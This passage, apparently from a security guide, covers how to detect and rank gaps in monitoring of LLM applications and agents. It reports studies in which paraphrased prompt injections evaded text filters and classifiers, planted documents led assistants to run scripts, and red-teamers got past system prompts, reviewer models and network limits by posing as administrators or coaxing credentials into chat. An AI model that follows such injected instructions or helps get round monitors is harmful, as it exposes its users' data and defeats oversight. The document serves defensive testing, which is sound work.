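In the study, Maiorano used two sets of attacks. Maiorano ran the first, a fixed set of 17, ten times against each application and counted "findings", or responses that showed a weakness. One attack could produce several findings because the testing software sent it to several addresses. The second set had 60 attack templates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the attacker's aim and avoid the original trigger words. For this set, Maiorano counted how many inputs the application blocked.

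These are the results for the application with only the text filter:

| Type of attack | Findings from the fixed set, without and with the filter | Original templates blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12, then 0 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Requests for the system prompt | 3, then 0 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 |
| Requests for sensitive information | 9, then 9 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 60 |
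| Access to tools without permission | 6, then 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| Excessive resource use | 10, then 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |

A team that used only the fixed set would conclude that the filter stops every prompt injection and every request for the system prompt. In the larger set, the filter missed four out of five injections even before anyone reworded them. The difference between the two sets is bigger than the effect of paraphrasing. The likely reason is that the fixed set contains the same famous attacks that the filter's patterns target, so the test mostly measured that overlap.

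The evidence for the effect of paraphrasing is weaker than it looks from the counts. The Wilson intervals for prompt injection overlap slightly, at 8% to 42% for the originals and 2% to 11% for the paraphrases. Maiorano reports a p-value of 0.04, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if paraphrasing had no effect. But that calculation treats the 100 paraphrases as independent, although they come from only 20 templates. The direction of the result isn't surprising, since the paraphrasing model had to avoid the trigger words, as an attacker who expects a text filter would.

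#### How a rate limit imitated a text filter

In the first version of the paraphrasing test, the two applications with budget controls appeared to block 98% to 100% of the attacks, even though one of them had no text filter. The testing software had sent 360 requests in quick succession, and the rate limit rejected nearly everything after the first five. The software counted each rejection as a block.

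Maiorano then added a 300-millisecond delay between requests, which kept the test below the limit. The application with only budget controls now blocked nothing. The one with every defence blocked 6 of 60 originals and 5 of 300 paraphrases, the same as the text filter alone.

The rate limit also affected the fixed set. The application with only budget controls produced no prompt-injection findings, even though nothing in it examined the text, because earlier attacks had used up the sender's allowance and the injections never got through. An attacker who sends one email a day would not reach this limit. The red team should run its variants at a realistic pace, and the teams should record which control blocked each run.

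#### Why status codes hide refusals

Every response from a web application includes a status code. The code 200 means success, 403 means the sender lacks permission, and 429 means the sender has made too many requests. The text filter in this study sent its refusals as normal answers with the code 200.

Maiorano's software also calculated a detection score from error codes alone, to imitate network monitoring that doesn't read the contents of responses. The score was zero for both the application without defences and the one with the text filter. A blue team relying on status codes could not distinguish a refused injection from a successful one, so it needs the guardrail's verdict in the log.

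Reading the answers helps only if the software recognises a refusal. An early version of the test searched for "I'm sorry", which also appeared in one application's standard reply, so it counted harmless replies as refusals. In a July follow-up, Maiorano removed the text filter and sent attacks straight to Gemini. A search for refusal phrases found no refusals, while an LLM judge found them in 56% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of attack. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two methods scored different variants and the judge was the same model it was judging.

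#### What the study leaves open

The four applications were small programs that mostly repeated their input. A fifth used Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full set of defences and gave the same blocking rates as the text filter, but this tested only one model. All the paraphrases came from a single model with one set of instructions, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 for whether they kept the attacker's aim. A person or a different model might find wordings that evade the filter more often.

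The study also recorded only what the filter blocked, not whether it raised alerts, so it doesn't show whether a blue team would have noticed the 6 blocked templates. Maiorano didn't run ordinary traffic through the filter either, so its rate of false alerts is unknown.

### What other detections observe

Other kinds of detection depend less on exact wording, but they fail in different ways.

| Detection | What it observes | How it can fail |
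|---|---|---|
| Signature | Exact text or a pattern | The attacker rewords the text, or a harmless text contains the pattern. |
| Trained classifier | Features of an input that it learned from examples | The input is in a form that was rare in its training data. |
| Whole-conversation analysis | Several messages together | The attack needs only one message, or the application keeps no history. |
| Rules on tool calls and data flows | The tool, the destination and where the data came from | The model rewrites the data, or harmless tasks follow the same path. |
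| Departure from usual behaviour | An agent's actions compared with its past actions | A legitimate task is new, or the attack uses familiar tools in a familiar order. |

#### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of attacks and harmless text, then scores new inputs and flags any that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged.

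Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers that screen the results of an agent's tool calls, using three test sets. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents at work, for example in banking or customer service. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without any attack, so every result was harmless. At their normal settings, the classifiers flagged between 0% and over 90% of these results. The third test set, BIPIA, contains injections hidden in emails, tables and answers about code.

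The table shows four of the classifiers. For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in that test set.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the normal setting | Attacks caught in BIPIA | Attacks caught in AgentDojo | Attacks caught in τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
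| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A team that chose a classifier by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard also gave its highest possible attack score to a harmless message confirming a password change. Liu found that its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. The training data also included most of the attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught these no more often (52.1%) than instructions that were not in its training data (55.8%). The form of the input apparently mattered more than the attack text. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both simulated agents, was trained on inputs that resembled tool results.

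False-positive rates were fairly similar for the two simulated agents, but they can change a lot with other inputs. Prompt Guard 2 flagged under 1% of harmless results in Liu's tests. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses much longer inputs, it flagged 95% of the harmless inputs in an email-summary task. The two tests may have used different versions and settings, but a team should still measure the rate on its own application.

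Security vocabulary is another common cause of false alerts. The best classifier that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on security or AI instructions. Raising the threshold didn't solve this, because many of the false positives had scores near the maximum. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested a classifier called Granite on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Granite flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three.

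A general-purpose LLM can also act as the classifier, but its results depend heavily on its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four versions of such a prompt on about 10,000 inputs. One version caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless inputs, while another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. A team that changes the prompt should therefore treat the classifier as a new detection.

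Most of these studies used fixed sets of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

#### Whole-conversation analysis

An attacker can spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared scoring each user message alone with scoring it together with the user's earlier messages. Including the earlier messages reduced missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2% of harmful conversations. It also reduced false positives from 51% to 22% of harmless conversations, perhaps because a suspicious sentence makes more sense in context. A 22% false positive rate is still far too high for alerts that people have to read.

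*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) matched text patterns in each message and combined the scores across the conversation. It missed 54 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). It also flagged none of the 60 conversations that had a single injection among ordinary messages. The researchers counted this as a success because they did not think isolated suspicious phrases should trigger a block. For a blue team, it means that an attack needing only one message could go undetected.

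#### Rules on tool calls and data flows

A rule can examine the agent's actions instead of the attacker's wording. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software that checks each outgoing tool call for its destination and for protected records. It allows calls to trusted destinations, blocks calls to untrusted ones, and uses an LLM to compare the message with the protected records for all others. In one example, the software stops an assistant from sending someone text based on a man's medical diagnosis, but lets it send the same person general advice on supporting him.

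A simpler rule could raise an alert whenever an agent reads an untrusted source and then calls a sensitive tool. Cai and colleagues tested FIDES, a system that works roughly this way, on 400 scenarios. In half of them, information from the source reached or influenced the tool call. FIDES missed 92 of these 200. It also raised false alarms in 106 of the other 200, because many harmless tasks read a web page and then write a report. The researchers' own system, NeuroTaint, missed 13 and raised 16 false alarms. It also compares meanings, tracks stored memories, and tests whether the agent would have made the same call without the untrusted text. The researchers designed the scenarios themselves. NeuroTaint works only after the agent has finished, so it suits an investigation better than a fast alert.

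Rules and classifiers for tool calls need the arguments and results in the log. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained models to recognise attacked sessions with and without this content. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. With only tool names, result lengths and a short code for the arguments, the score was 0.64. With the text of the arguments and results, the best model scored 0.975, catching 92.7% of attacks and flagging 7.1% of harmless sessions.

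Small changes were still hard to detect. A different model in the study caught 36.8% of attacks that altered only the arguments of a tool call, for example by substituting one file path for another, and 86.9% of attacks that altered both the arguments and the results.

#### Departures from usual behaviour

The last approach in the table compares an agent's actions with its normal behavior. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only tool-call records collected at the gateway the calls pass through, and doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. If an assistant normally searches for an order and then answers the customer, a sudden export of the whole customer table would stand out.

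Legitimate work changes, so a new product, a new tool or an unusual request could look like an attack, and an email to an attacker may look like any other email. Zavrak cites an earlier detector that was trained on 35,000 artificial traces and flagged 66.7% of harmless data. Zavrak also trained a model on harmless sessions before showing it any attacks. Without the text of the tool calls, this model did no better than guessing (0.51).

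### Why most alerts can be false

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts, because real attacks are rare. Suppose an application receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detection catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary inputs:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts take 84 hours, which would occupy more than ten full-time analysts. The analysts would probably stop checking carefully long before they reached the ninth real attack.

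Catching all 10 attacks would add only one real alert. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alerts and raise the share of alerts that are real to 8%. For half the alerts to be real, the detection could flag only about 1 in 11,000 ordinary inputs.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to published results, with an assumed 10 attacks among 100,000 items. Depending on the study, an item is a conversation, an agent session or a tool result.

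| Detection | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 90.8% | 1.2% | 1,200 | 0.75% |
| Zavrak, best model | 92.7% | 7.1% | 7,100 | 0.13% |
| Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo, from Liu | 82.2% | 1.0% | 1,000 | 0.8% |

*Peak + Accumulation* reports that 81.5% of the conversations flagged in its test were real attacks, but more than 5% of all conversations in that test were attacks. If only 10 in 100,000 conversations were attacks, less than 1% of those flagged by the same detection method would be real attacks.

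Combining detections can raise the share of alerts that are real. If a second rule also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, requiring both rules to match would produce alerts for about 8 attacks and 10 ordinary inputs a day, so nearly half the alerts would be real. In practice the mistakes are often related. Two text classifiers could easily flag the same security manual, so it's better to combine a text detection with one that examines actions.

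### Using context when one event looks harmless

An assistant that sends an email to an outside address may be helping a customer or stealing data, and the email log may look the same either way. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call a technique ambiguous when the usual data about it can't show whether the intent is malicious. Their work at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense concerns conventional networks, but the problem is the same for an agent's tool calls.

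They use three kinds of context to judge intent, which could apply to the email as follows:

- Peripheral context covers the surrounding circumstances, such as whether the organisation has written to this address before and whether the user's job involves customers.
- Chain context covers what happened before and after. The assistant may have read an outside document containing the same address a few seconds earlier.
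- Technique context covers details of the action itself, such as an attachment with 4,000 customer records.

Suppose an assistant sends 2,000 emails a day outside the organisation. Perhaps 60 go to an address that nobody there has used before, and in 2 of those, the address first appeared in a document the assistant had just retrieved. An analyst can't check 2,000 emails thoroughly, but can check the 2 flagged by a rule that combines both conditions. That rule would miss an attacker who uses an address the organisation already knows, such as a supplier's hacked account.

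Context also affects which logs are worth collecting. Cunningham and Feffer rate a log source by how detailed it is, how much data it produces, how quickly it arrives, how hard it is for an attacker to evade, how many versions of a technique it covers, and how much context it adds. A log of model inputs provides useful context, but the attacker controls much of its wording. The mail server's log contains less detail but is harder to evade, since a stolen file sent by email has to pass through the server.

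### Testing a proposed rule

Before a team relies on a new rule, it should test it on three kinds of input:

1. The original attack shows whether the rule works at all. The team should repeat the red team's exact input through the whole application and check that an alert reaches an analyst.
2. Unseen variants show whether the rule detects the attack step or only the original wording. Someone other than the rule's author should choose them, and they should include whole strategies that the author has not seen, not only rewordings of familiar ones.
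3. Ordinary traffic shows how many false alerts to expect. The team can run the rule on stored records from normal use, including the work of people who write about security.

The second test fails if the variants are too similar to the examples used to write the rule. Zavrak's detector without text content scored 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared tasks but 0.64 on new tasks, apparently because it had learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks.

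Artificial conversations are a poor substitute for ordinary traffic in the third test. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes an early test set of 183 harmless LLM-written conversations on subjects such as cooking and travel. They were short, polished and easy to distinguish from attacks, and they lacked the emotional or suspicious-looking messages that real users send, so the researchers set their detector's threshold using real conversations.

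The third test also needs far more inputs than the other two. The keyword rules in Shire and Kim's main test flagged none of 1,848 harmless prompts, but the upper end of the Wilson interval for the false-alert rate is still 0.2%. At 100,000 inputs a day, that rate could mean about 200 false alerts daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 38,000 harmless inputs with no alerts. Stored traffic makes this practical if someone investigates each match in case it is a real attack.

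These invented results compare two rules for detecting the planted document that makes an assistant run a script. The first is a signature that matches a phrase in the document. The second raises an alert if the script contains an outside address that also appears in the document.

| Test | Signature | Address rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 runs | 10 alerts | 10 alerts |
| 40 unseen variants, one run each | 4 alerts | 31 alerts |
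| 50,000 ordinary requests | 2 alerts | 15 alerts |

Both rules pass the first test, which is often the only one teams run. They differ on the second, where the Wilson intervals are 4% to 23% for the signature and 62% to 88% for the address rule. At 100,000 requests a day, the signature would cause about 4 false alerts and the address rule about 30. The team might keep both, using the signature to recognise this attacker and the address rule to detect the attack step more generally.

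The engineer will probably want to study the nine variants that the address rule missed and improve the rule. After that, the 40 variants are no longer unseen, so the next test needs new ones.

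## Ranking the detection gaps and retesting the fixes

A reason code such as NO RULE describes what went wrong in one run. Before anyone can fix the problem, the teams have to find its cause, compare it with the other causes and agree on a test the fix must pass.

### Finding the cause of each gap

SpecterOps' *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019) describes security monitoring as a funnel. Systems collect millions of events, rules turn a few hundred of them into alerts, and analysts sort the alerts and investigate the doubtful ones. A failure at one stage leaves nothing for the next stage to work on. The teams can therefore ask five questions about each partial or missed step:

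| Question | Codes if the answer is no | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did a system produce a usable record? | NO RECORD, INCOMPLETE | Developers add a log entry or a field. |
| Did the record reach the blue team's logs in time? | OUT OF REACH, LATE | An engineer connects the log source or speeds up its delivery. |
| Did a working rule cover it? | NO RULE, RULE FAILED | An engineer writes or repairs a rule. |
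| Did a useful alert reach someone expected to act? | UNDELIVERED, VAGUE, LATE | An engineer changes the alert's text, priority or recipient. |
| Did someone investigate the alert? | None; the teams record this separately | Managers change staffing, training or instructions. |

The teams should answer all five questions, even after the first "no". If the application doesn't log retrieved documents, the planted document at A3 has the code NO RECORD. If developers only add the log, A3 will probably still raise no alert at the retest, because nobody could have written a rule for a record that didn't exist. The plan should therefore include both the log and an alert rule.

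The last question can reveal a failure even when the monitoring worked. SpecterOps describes clients whose rule for a password-stealing technique raised an alert during a red-team exercise, but an analyst who knew little about the technique marked the alert as a false positive. A second rule would not have helped, and SpecterOps recommends documenting what each alert means and how to check it.

SpecterOps found in 2019 that most of its clients already collected enough logs to start writing rules, though defenders often blame missing logs first. But in the Picus tests, log collection problems caused half of all rule failures in 2025, a share that has since fallen. The Hacker News' *Why SIEM Rules Fail and How to Fix Them* (2025) lists the usual problems as overlooked log sources, badly configured collection software and wrong settings. All this evidence comes from conventional networks. Missing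 logs are probably a more common cause of detection failures in LLM applications, where software often leaves out the text of prompts and tool calls by default.

Good records don't guarantee a good investigation either. *APTInvestBench* (September 2026) tested eleven LLMs as investigators of network intrusions, counting only the attack actions that the available logs could prove. The models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of these actions on average, and cited enough of it in their reports to support 25.0%. Human analysts may do better or worse, but the result is a reason to be careful about closing a gap as soon as the log exists.

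Some causes lie outside the software. The ECB asks TIBER-EU teams to consider people and processes as well as technology. The *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a system that lacks a security update. The firm should install the update and also improve its process for installing updates. Similarly, if developers released a script tool without logging, the repair should include checking that the next tool has logging before it goes live.

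### Merging steps that share a cause

Suppose the script tool writes its log to a temporary disk that the application wipes every night. The debrief might find five partial or missed steps across three attack chains for this reason. All five need the same fix, sending the script tool's log to the central store, so they can be listed as one job with five affected steps.

The teams can check a proposed merger by asking whether one change would repair every step in the group. If the five steps also need three different rules, the list should have four entries: one for the log and one for each rule, with a note that the rules depend on the log. An entry such as "improve logging" is too broad, because no engineer could finish it and no test could confirm that it was done.

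Merging also changes the order of the list. A log source that affects five moderately important steps may deserve attention before a rule that affects one important step, but a list of symptoms wouldn't show this.

### Impact, visibility and difficulty

SpecterOps' *From Findings to Fixes* (2026) recommends ranking by three factors:

- the possible impact, meaning what an attacker could achieve, such as reaching customer data or interrupting the business;
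- the existing detection coverage, meaning how well the blue team can see the attack path;
- the difficulty of the repair, which may involve anything from changing one setting to redesigning a process.

SpecterOps gives the highest priority to an attack path that is both exploitable and invisible, because an attacker could follow it to the end without triggering an alert. Defenders normally start responding when they get an alert. Without one, nobody closes the account or disconnects the tool, so the attacker can repeat the attack and take more each time.

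The organisation also does not know whether someone has already used an invisible path. SpecterOps suggests searching older records for the same technique. This works for a NO RULE gap if the organisation still has the records, but not for a NO RECORD gap.

This advice applies to whole attack paths, so a single missed step doesn't automatically rank first. If A3 leaves no record but the script request at A4 raises a full alert in every run, before the script reads any data, the blue team can still detect the path. The gap at A3 would become urgent if the rule at A4 stopped working.

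SpecterOps gives more weight to harm that the red team actually caused than to a theoretical weakness. With an LLM, though, a low success rate can be misleading. If attempts are independent, an injection that works 1 time in 50 has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 emails. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a severe outcome only because testers rarely saw it. For attacks on agents, its severity ratings also consider how much the agent can do by itself, and whether the effects last into later sessions, spread to other agents, or can be undone.

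On difficulty, SpecterOps recommends making a one-day change that closes a severe path even while the organisation plans a longer structural repair. SpecterOps gives no formula for combining the three factors.

### Three ways to rank the repairs

#### Multiplying scores

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method that engineers have used since 1949 to find the ways in which a product or process could fail. Traditionally, a team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

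risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the failures that score highest.

Very different failures can get the same number. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares a life-threatening failure that is easy to detect (10 × 6 × 2) with one that is hard to detect but that customers would barely notice (2 × 6 × 10). Both score 120.

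The deeper problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying it by another score has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) show some of the consequences in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. Scores of 3, 8 and 8, with severity first, multiply to 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first product by 64 but the second by only 24. The 1,000 possible combinations produce just 120 different products, with large gaps between the highest ones.

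Shebl and colleagues also compared the scores of two hospital teams with reports of real errors involving two antibiotics. The teams' estimates of how often each error occurred had little relationship to the number of reports. The comparison used only 13 incidents, and hospital staff don't report every error, so it is weak evidence that the teams were wrong, but it illustrates how hard such estimates are to check.

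A security team would find occurrence even harder to score, because attackers choose what to do. OWASP AI Exchange advises assuming that attackers already know the injections in a test. The likelihood is therefore high if attackers can type directly into the application. For an indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether they can plant the text without anyone noticing.

Multiplication makes sense when the numbers are real quantities. If an attack costs £200,000, succeeds once every four years on average and goes unnoticed half the time, the expected cost of unnoticed attacks is £200,000 × 0.25 × 0.5, or £25,000 a year. A debrief can measure how often the test attacks go unnoticed, but not how often real attackers will try.

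Carmakers, who use FMEA heavily, have moved away from the product of the scores. The US trade body AIAG (2008) suggested that companies not use it as their main measure of risk. In a joint handbook with VDA, the German car industry association, AIAG (2019) replaced it with a table called Action Priority.

The user looks up the three scores in the table to get a rating of high, medium or low. Severity has the most influence, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou's life-threatening failure is rated high and the barely noticeable one low. A high rating requires an improvement or a written justification for not making one. A medium rating should have one or the other, and a low rating requires neither.

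The table avoids multiplying ordinal scores, but it can still leave a long list of equal priorities. When Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores, 32% were rated high. The table also suits a detection team poorly, because a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 6 or more is rated high however good the detection is. A debrief needs to separate the severe attacks that monitoring catches from those it misses.

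#### Ordered rules

A team can instead sort its gaps into groups, using rules that it applies in order. For example:

1. The attack caused severe harm, and no step in the chain raised a full alert.
2. The attack caused severe harm, and the first full alert came after it.
3. The attack caused severe harm, and a full alert came before it, but only in some runs or from only one log source.
4. Every other gap, starting with the most serious possible harm.

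These rules put severe, undetected attack paths first and need no arithmetic, so a manager can check why each gap is ranked where it is. They also prevent many trivial gaps from outweighing one serious one.

Their weakness is that they give little information about the order within a group. McElroy, Khorzad and colleagues (2016), in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, compared a simple high, medium and low rating with the traditional scores for 63 possible failures in moving patients from surgery to intensive care. The simple method rated 22 failures as high risk, all of them among the 24 with the highest risk priority numbers, but it could not rank those 22. It agreed less well with a different traditional score, rating only 6 of that score's top 12 as high risk.

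Two almost identical gaps can also land in different groups because someone rated one harm "severe" and the other "moderate". If the team keeps finding new severe gaps, it may never reach the fourth group, even for repairs that would take ten minutes.

#### Coverage per day of work

The third method ranks repairs by how much they achieve for the effort. The team gives each partial or missed step a weight for its importance, then calculates for each repair:

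value per day = total weight of the steps it would newly cover / days of work

The team chooses the repair with the highest value, removes the steps it covers, and recalculates the values, so that no step is counted toward two repairs. A repair that achieves nothing alone, such as a log without a rule, should be valued together with whatever it needs.

Always choosing the repair that covers the most weight per day can waste a fixed budget. Suppose the team has ten days. Repair X takes one day and covers steps with a total weight of 2, or 2 per day. Repair Y takes all ten days and covers a weight of 15, or 1.5 per day. The team would choose X first and then have too little time for Y, so it would cover a weight of 2 when it could have covered 15. With a short list, software can check every combination of repairs, and ten repairs have 1,024 combinations.

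The method also depends on guesses about importance and how long the work will take, and it favours easy fixes. It can overvalue several rules that rely on the same trace, since they fail together.

A practical compromise is to form the groups with the ordered rules, then choose repairs within each group by value per day. The team can also set aside a small share of its time for quick repairs further down the list, so that it doesn't keep postponing them.

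### When prevention is the better repair

Prevention closes some gaps better than a new alert would. If a script can send out a customer database in two minutes, an alert after one minute leaves an analyst almost no time to stop it. If the application never needs to contact unknown addresses, blocking those connections is simpler than asking someone to judge each one. Prevention also suits actions that nobody can undo and attacks that look exactly like normal work. Detection is more useful when an action is usually legitimate and blocking it would stop people from doing their jobs.

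In July 2026 NVIDIA's AI red team described its tests of several AI agents over the previous six months. The agents it exploited tended to share four weaknesses, and NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends a control for each. The table applies these controls to the planted-document chain and adds what monitoring should still look for.

| Control | What NVIDIA found without it | Effect on the attack chain | What still needs monitoring |
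|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Agents that held individual users' credentials would answer anyone on the internal network. | Stops an unauthorised person from asking about internal functions (A1). | Attacks through an authorised user, including planted documents (A3) |
| Sandboxing, which isolates the code that an agent runs | Testers could take control of a machine by asking the agent to write and run a script or install a package. | Prevents the script (A4) or limits the data it can reach (A5). | Permitted commands that install or run something malicious |
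| Network limits, which block every outside address except approved ones | Attackers could send data out or connect directly to the agent's machine. | Blocks the outgoing connection (A6). | Data that leaves through the chat or an approved address |
| Secret storage outside the agent's reach | Testers found access keys in files, command histories and the agent's working environment. | Keeps passwords from the script (A5). | Misuse of short-lived keys before they expire |

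NVIDIA wants these controls to be deterministic, always applying the same rule, and to run outside the model. Its testers regularly got past system prompts that told the agent to behave safely and second models that reviewed the agent's actions, often just by claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging the system. A reviewing model also tends to approve commands such as installing a package or running tests because developers use them all the time, but an attacker can use them to run almost anything.

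However, preventive controls fail too. In one set of NVIDIA's tests, network limits stopped the testers from sending stolen credentials to an outside machine, but the testers then gradually persuaded the agent to show them the credentials in the chat.

On conventional networks, prevention can vary widely between types of attack. Underhill reports that security controls stopped 69% of the simulated attacks in the 2026 Picus tests, but only 37% of those that began after the attacker had logged in. They stopped only about 10% of attempts to explore the network and gather data. Picus also warns that controls weaken over time as people change settings and connections between products break.

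A preventive control therefore needs its own log and, for serious attempts, its own alert. Detecting a blocked attempt can be easier than detecting the attack directly. If an agent should contact only five addresses, a blocked connection to a sixth is unusual enough to investigate, although a misconfigured software update could also cause one. NVIDIA's testers also reported that network limits slowed them down. They had to do everything through the agent, restart sessions after it refused requests, and work around its output filters. This extra activity would give a blue team more to notice.

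Blocking one step can hide gaps at later steps. If developers block A4, any gaps at A5 and A6 remain and will matter again if the block fails. Those gaps should stay on the list, perhaps with a lower priority.

### What a finished entry contains

A finished entry should let an engineer who missed the debrief do the work and show that it succeeded. This example is invented:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
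| Gap | No rule examines the scripts that the assistant asks to run (NO RULE). |
| Evidence | The 20 run records for A4, the matching tool-call entries, and a list of the alert queues searched |
| Affected steps | A4, and the script request in a second chain that begins with an email |
| Proposed rule or log source | Raise an alert when a script contains an outside address that also appears in a retrieved document. |
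| Owner | A named detection engineer |
| Deadline | 18 December 2026 |
| Passing test | Full alerts within five minutes in at least 36 of 40 runs of unseen variants, and no more than 15 alerts on 50,000 ordinary requests |
| Accepted risk | The rule will miss a script that assembles the address from parts. The application's owner accepts this until March 2027. |

Keeping the gap separate from the proposed repair lets the blue team agree that the gap exists but reject the repair. The ECB notes that defenders may know internal reasons why a red team recommendation wouldn't work.

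The ECB's remediation plan has most of these fields. It also requires a root cause, the risk of doing nothing and, where relevant, the risk of the repair. For example, logging retrieved documents stores more private text, and adding a rule gives analysts more to read. Each finding has an owner, and one manager is responsible for the whole plan.

The passing test is the field teams are most likely to leave vague. "The rule works" could mean that it once recognised the red team's original text. The example requires alerts in 90% of 40 runs, but 36 alerts would be compatible with a true rate of 77% (Wilson interval). The lower end of the interval would reach 90% with alerts in all of 35 runs or in 52 of 53. A team might reasonably accept the weaker test for an ordinary gap and require the stronger one for a severe, invisible path.

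The ECB permits a firm to leave a gap open if the risk is within the firm's own limits, or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but the firm has to justify its decision. OWASP AI Exchange adds that a successful attack may be acceptable if an alert and a quick response would limit the harm. The entry for the gap should then name that alert, so that the team reconsiders the decision if the alert stops working.

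Accepting a risk doesn't improve the step's outcome. AIAG (2020) corrected its handbook to say that if a company takes no action, the risk and the Action Priority stay the same. The debrief still lists a missed step as missed, along with the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date for reviewing the decision.

### Retesting a repair

Engineers can finish a repair without closing the detection gap. The improvement process in VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) includes an owner and a deadline for each action, and confirmation that the action was effective. SpecterOps treats checking that new detections work as a separate task and thinks most organisations skip it.

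The retest should repeat the three-part test for a proposed rule (the original attack, unseen variants and ordinary traffic), but with the fix running in live monitoring.

A retest that leaves out ordinary traffic can make a poor fix look excellent. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compared methods of recognising an agent's risky actions on the AgentDojo test set, using an older model, GPT-4o. Sentinel and GuardAgent each missed only 5% of the risky cases and the paper's own method missed 4%, so all three would pass a retest that used only attacks. But Sentinel also flagged 90% of the harmless cases, GuardAgent flagged 65%, and the paper's own method flagged 37%.

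A team that wants to measure improvement should run the old and new versions of a rule on the same records. Otherwise, a rise from 12 alerts in 20 runs to 18 in 20 might only mean that the second set of variants was easier to detect. A new log source has no earlier records, so the team has to repeat the original variants as well as try new ones.

The retest can also leave the rule largely untested. Suppose developers update the model while the engineer is writing the rule, and the injection then fails in 19 of 20 runs. In the remaining run, the assistant requests a script and the rule raises an alert. The rule has been tested only once, which isn't enough to show that the gap is closed. The red team can send the tool call by hand to get enough runs.

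Finally, the team should repeat a few attack steps it detected before, because a new rule uses computing power and could conceivably cause an older one to time out. If a fix fails its retest, its entry goes back on the list with the new evidence.

### Changes that should trigger another test

A passing result applies to the application as it was when tested. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* recommends retesting high-risk agents every three months and others every six months, with an additional test after any significant change, such as a new model or tool connection. With a three-month schedule alone, a detection could stay broken for most of a quarter.

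| Change | How it can break a detection | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The model phrases its tool calls differently or follows injections that the old one ignored. | Whole attack chains, and any rule that depends on the agent's usual behaviour |
| New system prompt or guardrail | A refusal has new wording, or a control blocks a step earlier. | Injection steps, with a check of which control acted |
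| New tool or permission | The attacker has a route that no rule covers. | New steps for that tool, and every chain that could use it |
| New source of documents | Untrusted text enters without the usual identifier or filter. | Planting and retrieval steps for that source |
| New log format, retention period or sampling rate | A rule searches for a field that has a new name, or the record no longer exists. | The logging checks, then one run of each detected step |

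The last kind of change is easy to overlook because the application behaves as before. *APTInvestBench* measured how well the investigating models performed after they lost some log sources and had records only from individual computers. Total coverage fell by just 1.6 percentage points, but the models no longer gave enough evidence for 35.5% of the attack actions they had covered before, although the remaining logs still contained it. The total stayed almost level, so they must have covered other actions that they had previously missed. Some of this may be normal variation between runs. A blue team should still compare results step by step after a logging change, because total coverage can stay stable even when the team can no longer detect a particular step.

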